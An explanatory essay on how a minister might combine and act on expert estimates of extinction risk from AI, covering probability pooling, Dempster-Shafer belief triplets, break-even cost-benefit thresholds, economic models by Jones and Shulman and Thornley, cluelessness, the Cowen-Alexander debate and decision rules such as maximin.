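The format of the answer to a question can matter far more than its wording. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the institute instead asked for a chance of "1 in X" and listed the odds of events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Both formats can bias the answer, because someone who has to give a percentage may see 1% as the lowest sensible answer, while a list of rare events gives people tiny numbers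 to choose from.

Researchers can also ask people about their concerns instead of asking for a probability. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which AI researchers said in their own words what worried them most. Only 3% named an existential threat, behind concerns including malicious use (11%) and misinformation (9%). This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud that is happening now. So a median of 10% doesn't mean that half the field is preoccupied with extinction.

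### Two ways to average

Suppose a minister has one adviser who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20% and another who puts it at 0.12%. Worried and sceptical forecasters ended a long debate with these two figures as their medians. The obvious way to combine them is the arithmetic mean:

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ **10%**

Another way is to average the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

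√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

To turn the odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds: 0.0173/1.0173 ≈ **1.7%**.

The two answers differ by a factor of six, and the minister can't choose between them without deciding why the advisers disagree. The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the advisers has the right picture of AI and the minister thinks each is equally likely to be that one. In that case, it is the same sum over cases that Ord and colleagues used for arguments that might be flawed. For example, the sceptic may believe that nobody can build superintelligent AI this century, while the worried adviser believes that somebody will. Only one of them can be right, so a compromise between their theories wouldn't help.

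The geometric mean of the odds suits advisers who have the same general view of AI and have read the same evidence, but weigh it differently. Under Bayes' rule, a new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a number that reflects its strength. If the advisers disagree about that number, taking the geometric mean of their odds amounts to using a number between theirs. For two possible outcomes and equal weights, this method is the same as logarithmic pooling, which Lohn recommends for experts who interpret the same evidence differently.

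The methods also respond differently to a very low estimate. If the sceptic says one in a billion instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean is still 10%, but the geometric mean drops to about 0.0016%. An estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are. Some AI researchers in the survey answer 0% and others 100%, so an analyst would have to change those answers before using the geometric mean.

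Suppose researchers now find a warning sign that is five times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. Each adviser multiplies their odds by five. The minister can average the advisers' new probabilities, or apply the same factor of five to the old average. The geometric mean gives about 8% either way, a property called external Bayesianity. The arithmetic mean gives 28% if the advisers update first and 36% if the minister averages first. These two answers differ because the minister still gives the advisers equal weight. The worried adviser thought the warning sign more likely than the sceptic did, so finding it makes that adviser more credible. If the minister raises that adviser's weight from 50% to about 64%, the answer is 36% in both cases.

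The arithmetic mean seems easier to defend for two groups this far apart, because they appear to disagree about how the world works and not just about how to read a particular experiment. The choice of weights then matters more than the choice of formula. A minister who gives the worried adviser only a 10% chance of being right gets an average of 2.1%, close to the geometric mean.

Combining more estimates helps only if they are based on different information. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the extinction question. Their answers clustered around 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 100%. Developers train these models on overlapping text, which probably includes articles about the surveys of researchers. Counting the models as 241 independent experts would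 therefore produce a combined estimate with far too little uncertainty.

### Splitting a probability into evidence and ignorance

Before any averaging, Lohn would have each expert report three numbers, [C, N, I], that add up to 1, instead of a single probability. C is the expert's certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is the certainty that there won't, and I is ignorance.

A murder trial shows how this differs from ordinary probability. A witness who is 80% reliable says that Colonel Mustard did it. If she is unreliable, the jury learns nothing from her testimony, so the remaining 20% is ignorance, not evidence of his innocence. The triplet for guilt, innocence and ignorance is [0.8, 0, 0.2].

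Belief is C, the strength of the evidence in favour. Plausibility is what the evidence against does not rule out, so it equals C + I, or 1 − N. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing C by C + N. The half-hidden die from earlier has the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so the probability of a star is 1/6 ÷ (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3.

Experts who give very different probabilities can therefore have the same Belief. Before their debate, the worried and sceptical forecasters put the risk at 25% and 0.1%, which are 250 times apart. Lohn shows that the following triplets would produce those figures:

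- Sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], so the probability is 0.0005/0.5 = 0.1%
- Worried group: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], so the probability is 0.0005/0.002 = 25%

With these numbers, the groups would agree that there is almost no evidence for a catastrophe. They would disagree about the evidence against it and about how much remains unknown. Plausibility would be about 50% for the sceptics and nearly 100% for the worried group.

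Nobody asked the forecasters for triplets, though, and Lohn says the reasons they gave suggest different levels of Belief. The worried group cited more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, and the sceptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The arithmetic alone can't show whether their Beliefs differ, because you can give any two probabilities above zero, even 0.1% and 99%, the same Belief if you make C small enough and choose N to fit.

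### Combining the triplets

Lohn then takes two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Suppose that neither admits any ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and that each has independent evidence. The analyst multiplies the parts in every combination:

- Both say catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both say no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They contradict each other: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29

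Dempster's rule and Yager's rule differ in how they treat the 0.29 assigned to contradictions. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards it and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 so that the total is 1 again, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts it as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

If the experts' remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance instead, the result is very different. Their triplets become [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], which never contradict each other, so the combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8) = 0.32. Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is only 30% reliable and therefore multiplies C and N by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance.

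| What the analyst assumes | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
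| As above, but the experts share their evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The first two rows illustrate Lohn's best argument. An expert who says "15%" could mean either row, and an analyst who doesn't ask which one has to guess. The combined Belief is nearly eight times as high in one as in the other.

### Where the method breaks down

Lohn's conversion from triplets to probabilities is unreliable when ignorance is high. For example, Lohn offers [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] as one possible meaning of a 25% estimate, and dividing C by C + N gives 0.25. But Lohn also remarks that, from a Bayesian point of view, ignorance amounts to assuming even odds. Splitting the 0.996 evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives a probability of catastrophe of 0.001 + 0.498 = 0.499, or about 50%.

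The formula produces 25% by leaving out ignorance, which assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the little already found. That is a reasonable guess for a die with three faces showing, but a poor one when 99.6% of the relevant information is missing. For an expert with the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85], the formula gives 0.15/0.15, a 100% probability of catastrophe, because the expert has no evidence against it. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives a more sensible 57.5%, but that depends on how you list the outcomes. If you count "AI transforms the world safely" and "AI stalls" as separate possibilities, catastrophe gets a third of the ignorance instead of half.

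Dempster's rule depends on a starting point too. The combined 4.2% is lower than either expert's estimate, which Lohn explains by saying that both experts are supplying independent evidence against catastrophe. This is true only if they began at even odds, in which case something persuaded them to come down to 15% and 20%. If both began at 1%, their evidence pointed strongly towards catastrophe, and Bayes' rule gives a very different answer. The odds for 15% and 20% are 0.176 and 0.25, and the starting odds are 1/99. Multiplying the experts' odds together counts the starting odds twice, so we have to divide by them once:

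0.176 × 0.25 / (1/99) ≈ 4.4

Odds of 4.4 are a probability of about 81%. The same pair of estimates can therefore be combined into 4% or 81%, depending on what the experts believed before they saw their evidence, which most of them have never stated.

Discarding contradictions can also lead to absurd results. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is a concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so Dempster's rule treats it as certain. Yager's rule avoids this by assigning nearly all the weight to "unknown", which reflects the disagreement better but doesn't help in choosing a treatment.

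Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability and causation, made a more basic criticism in a 1990 paper. Lohn quotes Pearl's view there that Belief and Plausibility offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But Pearl also argued that updating beliefs in this way breaks basic rules of plausible reasoning, and that the results can't support rational decisions.

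A puzzle about three prisoners shows the kind of problem he had in mind. Officials have drawn lots to execute one of them. The first prisoner asks a guard, who always tells the truth, to name one of the other two who will live. If both will live, the prisoner doesn't know how the guard chooses between them. His Belief that he will die is 1/3 before the guard answers, and Dempster's rule raises it to 1/2 whichever prisoner the guard names. He knows this in advance, so he has no reason to stay at 1/3 until the guard speaks. A minister who updated this way could change policy after receiving a report, no matter what it said.

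Lohn accepts that the choice of method can produce "strange and varied outcomes" and that no method is always best. Experts may also be worse at judging Belief than probability, because they have had less practice. Lohn mainly wants to describe risk more clearly, and the triplets help with that even if nobody combines them. The combined figures are much harder to rely on. Ignorance pushes Plausibility close to 1 for almost any poorly understood event, so a high Plausibility alone is a weak reason to act.

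### What to ask for besides a number

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An adviser who answers "10%, with little evidence either way" is telling the minister to expect the figure to change, unlike one who answers "10%, and I have good reasons on both sides." Axios reports that people inside AI companies sometimes use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and a minister who hears only the number can't tell which of these the adviser means.

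The minister also needs to know which outcome the estimate covers, by what date, and what the adviser assumes governments and companies will do. Williams's 70% and Irving's 50% can't be averaged until both have given estimates for the same event. It would help to ask what each adviser would have estimated before seeing the main evidence, and how much of that evidence the other advisers have seen. Without those answers, nobody can tell whether estimates of 15% and 20% should combine to 4%, 17% or 81%.

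If an official then presents a combined figure, the minister should ask for the separate estimates and for the result from at least one other method of combining them. For the advisers at 20% and 0.12%, the two methods give 10% and 1.7%. If the two figures would lead to different decisions, it is worth asking the advisers whether they hold rival theories of AI or weigh the same evidence differently.

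## When do estimates orders of magnitude apart support the same action?

If one adviser puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20% and another puts it at 0.12%, a minister may not need to find out who is right before deciding on a measure. Even the lower figure may justify a cheap measure that would remove a good part of the risk, and even the higher one may not justify an expensive measure that would achieve little. The disagreement affects the decision only if the level of risk at which the measure becomes worth its cost lies between the two estimates.

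### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if the minister does nothing, and *L* the loss it would cause. The measure costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk. Without it, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the probability falls to (1 − *r*)*p*, but the minister also pays *C*. The measure is therefore worth adopting if:

(1 − *r*)*pL* + *C* < *pL*

Subtracting (1 − *r*)*pL* from both sides leaves *C* < *rpL*. Dividing by *rL* then gives the break-even probability, p\*, which *p* has to exceed:

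p\* = *C*/(*rL*)

If every estimate lies on the same side of p\*, the dispute over the estimates does not affect the choice.

The next table uses invented measures and illustrative numbers. The loss *L* is $3.3 quadrillion, which values the lives of the 330 million people in the United States at $10 million each. The $10 million figure is close to the value US agencies use for a life saved by a safety rule. In the first row, p\* is $100 billion divided by 5% of *L*, or about 0.06%.

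| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability | Adviser at 0.12% | Adviser at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety programme | $100 billion | 5% | 0.06% | Accepts | Accepts |
| The same programme, less effective | $100 billion | 1% | 0.3% | Rejects | Accepts |
| Halt to frontier AI | $20 trillion | 50% | 1.2% | Rejects | Accepts |

Each adviser's estimate of the risk is the same in the first and second rows. They disagree about what to do in the second row because the programme works less well. So the useful argument is often about *r* and *C*, even when everyone is arguing about *p*.

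The minister can also use the formula to work out *r*, the share of the risk the programme would have to remove. That share is about 2.5% for the adviser who puts the risk at 0.12%, and about 0.015% for the adviser who puts it at 20%. Whether $100 billion could remove 2.5% of the risk is a narrower question than how likely extinction is, and researchers can at least examine what the programme contains. It is still a hard question, because *r*, like the probability of extinction, can't be estimated from past catastrophes.

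Each adviser also needs to supply their own *r*, because the reasons for a high *p* can be reasons for a low *r*. An adviser may put *p* at 20% because they think nobody has any idea how to control a superintelligent system. If they therefore expect the programme to remove only 0.01% of the risk, they should reject it, even though the sceptic accepts it.

When the advisers' estimates fall on opposite sides of the break-even probability, the minister has to combine them, but only precisely enough to tell whether the result is above or below break-even. The two ways of averaging 20% and 0.12% gave 10% and 1.7%. Both are above the break-even probability of 1.2%, so a minister who trusted either average would order the halt. Under the arithmetic mean, giving the worried adviser a 6% chance of being right would be enough to justify it. This argument for a halt is weaker than it looks, because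 the $20 trillion and the 50% are made up, and real estimates of either could differ by a large factor.

### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply a test of this kind to real proposals. They want the US government to fund a decade of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the total cost to be less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

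They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give at least 17% for the century, or about 1.85% per decade. Instead of estimating *r*, they estimate how far the measures would lower the risk over the decade, and settle on at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

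- If the world population is under nine billion, at least 5/9 of Americans would die in such a catastrophe, so the measures save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, leaves **$646 billion**.

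The measures pass even though most of these assumptions make them look less worthwhile. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive now, so the case doesn't depend on future generations.

The weakest number is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. On the cautious assumptions, the measures break even if they reduce the risk by about 0.06 points. That is only 3% of the decade's risk on Ord's estimates, but someone who puts the decade's risk at 0.1% would have to believe the measures remove more than 60% of it to support them. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 points by claiming that, across a large set of worlds like ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one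 in a thousand. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail.

The argument is better for pandemics. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens roughly once a century and cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures would cost less than that. A sceptic can accept this argument without any view on events that have never happened.

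Nothing comparable exists for AI, but the AI measures would cost at most $10 billion, a small part of the total. At the same values, they would break even if they lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. If all of the sceptical adviser's 0.12% risk fell within this decade, the measures would need to remove a little over 1% of that risk to break even.

### How much of national income?

The break-even formula treats every dollar as equally painful to lose. That is reasonable for a $100 billion programme, but not for large risks and large costs. Under the formula, the adviser whose estimate is 20% should be willing to pay up to $330 trillion for the halt, which is $1 million per American and more than ten times the country's annual output.

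In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones avoids this problem by assuming that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. In his model, people live through one dangerous period of about ten years and choose what share of their income to spend on reducing the risk. He starts from a 1% chance of extinction and assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of that risk. He also assumes that spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of the part that can be eliminated.

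Whether to spend anything at all depends on a product of two numbers:

- **What the avoidable risk is worth.** After ten years, an average American's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption. The avoidable risk is half of 1%, so avoiding it is worth 0.5% × 120 = 0.6 years of GDP.
- **How well the money works.** A year's GDP removes half the avoidable risk, and people have ten years in which to spend, so this number is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

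If the product is below 1, people should spend nothing. Here it is 3, and Jones finds that they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

The product is proportional to the risk, so it reaches 1 when the risk is about 0.33%. Jones's model therefore also has a break-even probability, and the adviser's estimate of 0.12% is below it. If the spending were a fifth as effective, the break-even probability would rise to about 1.7%, and even someone who believed the original 1% estimate should spend nothing.

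Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model ten million times, drawing the risk at random from between 0% and 2% and varying the other inputs too. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, but 12.8% of the runs still gave zero. Very few of those runs can have had a tiny risk, so most of the zeros must come partly from ineffective spending.

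These results are less of a compromise between worried and sceptical people than they seem. When the risk is equally likely to be any value between 0% and 2%, only 6% of the draws fall below 0.12%, so the sceptics' view has little effect on the average. The 8.1% is also an average of the budgets that would be best in each run if people knew which run they were in. The best single budget for people who don't know could be higher or lower.

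Gilson (2026) reports for Stanford's business school that Jones now suggests spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and says the right amount is far above present spending. Jones points to COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a death rate of around 0.3%. The comparison shows that people will pay a great deal to avoid dying, though Jones accepts that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. It also gives little evidence of what the AI spending would achieve, which determines whether the recommended amount is 15.8% or nothing.

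### How much risk is growth worth?

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs. He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to see what the answer depends on.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times consumption. The expected loss is 6%, so it is worth continuing. But as people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to another dollar of consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10%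 gain.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number written γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling your consumption halves the value of your next dollar. When γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, the stopping points are:

- γ = 1: a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when *c* = e⁴ ≈ **55**. That takes 40 years, with a total risk of extinction of about **33%**.
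- γ = 2: a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* = 11/7 ≈ **1.57**. That takes four and a half years, with a total risk of about **4%**.

With γ = 3, the acceptable total is about 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ, because the expected loss is 12% from the start.

Jones then considers a single gamble, in which extinction either happens when people adopt the AI or never happens. The table gives the highest risk of extinction they should accept if the alternative is a world without the AI that grows at 2% a year.

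| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, the benefit of consumption has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth hardly changes the answer. Longer lives do change it, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do.

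The table gives break-even probabilities for AI itself. If AI would halve the death rate, both advisers should go ahead, because 20% and 0.12% are both below the cutoff for every γ. If AI would only make people richer, and γ is 2 or 3, the adviser who estimates 20% should refuse and the adviser who estimates 0.12% should accept. Learning whether AI will extend lives would do more to bring them to agreement than learning whether growth will be extremely fast.

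Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the cutoff. With γ = 3 and infinite consumption, the extra weight lowers it from 2.6% to 0.9%, since there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the cutoff from 27% to 91%, because everyone born later lives longer.

Most of these cutoffs are probably too high to guide policy. Halving the death rate would mean a life expectancy of 200 years, and the model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, though Jones notes that waiting while people make the technology safer may be better. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* adds a possible pause and other sources of growth to his model, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risk.

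### What a halt gives up

The cost of a halt should also include the deaths of people waiting for a cure. If AI could halve the US death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, as Jones supposes, a one-year delay would lead to 1.65 million more American deaths. At $10 million per life, that adds $16.5 trillion to the $20 trillion in the invented example and raises the break-even probability from 1.2% to 2.2%. A ten-year delay would raise it to about 11%. The adviser whose estimate is 20% would still accept the halt, and would reject it only if the delay were longer than about 19 years.

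That calculation overstates the case for AI, because it assumes the medical benefits are certain and available immediately. But leaving them out would assume they are worth nothing, and a person with a fatal illness has good reason to object to that.

Because AI might also protect people from other catastrophes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a risk of extinction of up to 2% from continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. Someone who uses a break-even probability therefore has to say whether it covers one release, one company or the whole of AI development.

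### When a measure might raise the risk

So far *r* has been positive, but it could be negative. A national halt could hand the lead to a foreign developer who takes less care, and publishing safety research could help people build more capable systems. If *r* is negative, the formula no longer gives a threshold, and a higher estimate of the risk strengthens the case against the measure.

Uncertainty about whether a programme lowers or raises the risk quickly shrinks *r*. Suppose the $100 billion programme has a 60% chance of removing 5% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 5%. On average it removes 0.6 × 5% − 0.4 × 5% = 1%, and the break-even risk rises from 0.06% to 0.3%. The programme moves from the first row of the earlier table to the second, and the sceptical adviser no longer supports it. At even odds, *r* is zero and no estimate of the risk can justify the programme.

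This calculation still assumes that somebody can supply the 60%. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, asks what happens when nobody can. She begins with an easy case. If you stop to help an old woman across the road, you slightly delay many other people, which changes who meets whom and which children are born, and one of those children might become a murderous dictator. But not helping her could have the same result, and you have no reason to think either possibility more likely. They cancel out in the expected value, so you should help her.

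Other cases have no such symmetry. Charities that hand out bed nets against malaria save children's lives, which also affects the size of the population for decades. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population would be good. They draw on different evidence, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and it doesn't justify giving each side 50%.

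Greaves suggests that a person in this position may have to hold a whole set of probabilities instead of a single one. A halt to AI could have a positive expected value under some of those probabilities and a negative one under others. Under the most permissive rule she considers, you may choose any option unless some other option is better under every probability in the set, so halting and not halting are both allowed. Other decision rules give different answers. Greaves also says that the sceptic's reply, that you should just settle on a credence as best you can and act on it, may be correct in the end.

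*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a 2019 discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. By contrast, a commenter in the online discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* points out that similar doubts apply to looking after yourself, yet still doesn't intend to wander blindly into the road.

The commenter is right that cluelessness is no argument for doing nothing, because doing nothing also has unforeseeable effects. But people have a lot of experience with roads and none with halting a technology like this one. The cluelessness objection also affects some measures far more than others. The effect of a national halt depends on how every rival responds. The effect of isolating test environments better, so that AI agents can't break out of them, depends much less on how others react, and it is hard to think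 of a plausible way that better isolation would make a catastrophe more likely.

### Tiny probabilities and the price of extinction

A large enough *L* can make any measure look worthwhile. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. At $10 million per life, the loss from extinction would be $10²³, and the $100 billion programme that removes 5% of the risk would break even at one in 50 billion. Everyone's estimate in the dispute would be above that, but their agreement wouldn't justify the programme, because the same reasoning would have them approve one that cost ten thousand times as much, far more than the world produces in a year. Anyone who saw a one-in-50-billion chance that the programme itself would cause extinction could also use this arithmetic to reject it.

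Shulman and Thornley think this is why governments can't base policy on the interests of all future generations. Voters would reject a government that did, because it would have to pay researchers to abandon even slightly risky technologies, build isolated underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all. Häggström, who is much more worried about AI, is also wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses. He takes seriously the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk to everyone alive, but he won't call such a risk forbidden on that basis alone.

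The estimates that people dispute are not tiny. For the adviser whose estimate is 0.12%, the programme that removes 5% of the risk lowers each American's chance of dying by about 1 in 17,000, roughly half the yearly risk of dying on US roads. Governments regularly act on risks of that size.

The $10 million figure suits the sceptic's estimate better than the worried adviser's. US agencies base it mainly on the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, and studies of such pay often look at changes in risk of about 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. On the worried adviser's estimate of 20%, the same programme lowers the risk by one percentage point, about a hundred times the change these studies usually examine. The amount people pay can't keep rising in proportion to the risk,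 because their money is limited.

The figure of $10 million per person may also be too low. Jones's calculations treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people see these cases differently, and that agreeing with them could mean accepting less risk. The illustrative *L* also leaves out everyone outside the United States.

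An error in *L* matters less when the advisers are this far apart. If extinction were twice as bad as the $3.3 quadrillion estimate, the halt would break even at 0.6%, and if it were five times as bad, at 0.24%. The advisers would still disagree in both cases. At ten times, break-even would be about 0.12%, and the sceptic would be nearly indifferent about whether to halt.

### Does not knowing favour going ahead?

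The economist Tyler Cowen thinks it is a mistake to argue about the probability at all. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism" and favors going ahead with AI. He writes that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would bring, and nobody can foresee the results of AI, so every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He adds that destruction is easier to imagine than a complicated world that muddles through, so people who think about the future for a long time tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

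The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy of the title is to say that a situation is completely uncertain and conclude that it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen, but we wouldn't relax. He tries three ways of repairing Cowen's argument:

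- **Inventions don't usually wipe out humanity.** That is one possible reference class. Another is the arrival of a more intelligent species, and Alexander says that each of those replaced the one before it.
- **Extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes.** You can list a hundred things the aliens might want, but that doesn't make each of them 1% likely.
- **Nobody has proved that AI is dangerous.** Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody had proved that the virus spread between people either.

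These replies refute the claim that uncertainty makes extinction unlikely. But Alexander's own rule of assigning 50% under total ignorance is no more secure, because it also depends on how you list the outcomes. He doesn't rely on it for AI. He says he has thought about that question, and he puts the chance of extinction at 33%.

His three readings leave out the strongest part of Cowen's essay, which is about *C* and *r* rather than *p*. Cowen denies that anyone can choose to keep things as they are. He expects the long period of American dominance and slow technological change to end whatever happens with AI, so holding back would also lead into the unknown, without AI's benefits or its help against other existential risks. He sees no prospect of international cooperation, and asks why anyone would want to wait for a "more Chinese" version of the problem. In break-even terms, he is arguing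 that a halt has a large *C* and an *r* that could be close to zero or negative.

This is a reasonable way to oppose a halt, but it depends on the kind of forecast that Cowen says nobody can make. If radical agnosticism rules out a confident prediction of extinction, it also rules out confidence that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad", or that rivals would overtake a country that slowed down. Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility", which could mean 0.1% or 5%. Those figures lie on opposite sides of the 1.2% threshold for the illustrative halt, so Alexander is right to ask for a number.

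For cheaper measures, the two men's disagreement about probability may not matter. Cowen supports work on making AI systems do what people intend, and has paid for some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, but he resists giving governments more power. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) reproduces the description of a podcast he recorded soon afterwards. According to that description, he argues that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom for a risk that is far from certain. Lost freedom is also part of *C*, but it has no standard monetary value, as a life does.

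## Which decision rule fits when no single probability can be trusted?

For the hypothetical $20 trillion halt, one adviser's estimate of 0.12% fell below the break-even probability and the other's estimate of 20% fell above it. A minister who can't tell which adviser is right, and doesn't trust an average of the two, needs another way to choose. A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options based on their possible outcomes and whatever is known about the probabilities. Several rules suit this situation, and they can lead to opposite choices from the same facts.

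### One table for all the rules

Suppose the minister is choosing a national policy for the next generation of frontier AI. The result depends on whether alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, proves easy or hard. These payoffs are invented, with a halt counted as zero:

| Option | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 90 | −400 |
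| Halt | 0 | 0 |

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, divide such a choice into two steps. The minister should first remove any dominated option, meaning one that another option matches or beats in every column and beats in at least one. For example, proceeding would dominate badly designed safeguards that yielded 90 and −1,000. The second step is to choose among the remaining options, which here are all three in the table because none is dominated. Dominitz and Manski say there is no single best way to do that, only reasonable ways.

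The most familiar is expected value with one credence. If *p* is the probability that alignment is hard, the options are worth:

- Proceed: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*
- Safeguards: 90(1 − *p*) − 400*p* = 90 − 490*p*
- Halt: 0

Proceeding and using safeguards are equally good when 10 = 610*p*, or *p* ≈ 1.6%. Using safeguards and halting are equally good when 90 = 490*p*, or *p* ≈ 18%. The minister should therefore proceed below 1.6%, use safeguards between 1.6% and 18%, and halt above 18%.

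*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces this use of personal beliefs to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. Savage showed that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways chooses as if maximising expected value with some set of probabilities. Following this rule can lead to very cautious choices. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who follows it gives up a substantial share of consumption even in a case where the long-run risk of extinction seems almost negligible.

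The advisers' 0.12% and 20% now stand for their estimates of the probability that alignment is hard. The sceptic, at 0.12%, proceeds, and the worried adviser, at 20%, halts. The two averages from earlier, 10% and 1.7%, both lead to safeguards, though 1.7% is only just high enough.

### Choosing the best worst case

Under maximin, the minister looks only at the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −1,000, −400 and 0, so the minister halts.

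The rule comes from work by John von Neumann and Abraham Wald between the 1920s and the 1940s. Von Neumann was studying games, where it makes sense to expect the worst because your opponent is trying to bring it about. Nature isn't an opponent, but someone worried about deceptive AI systems might think the comparison with a game fits AI better than it fits natural risks such as the weather.

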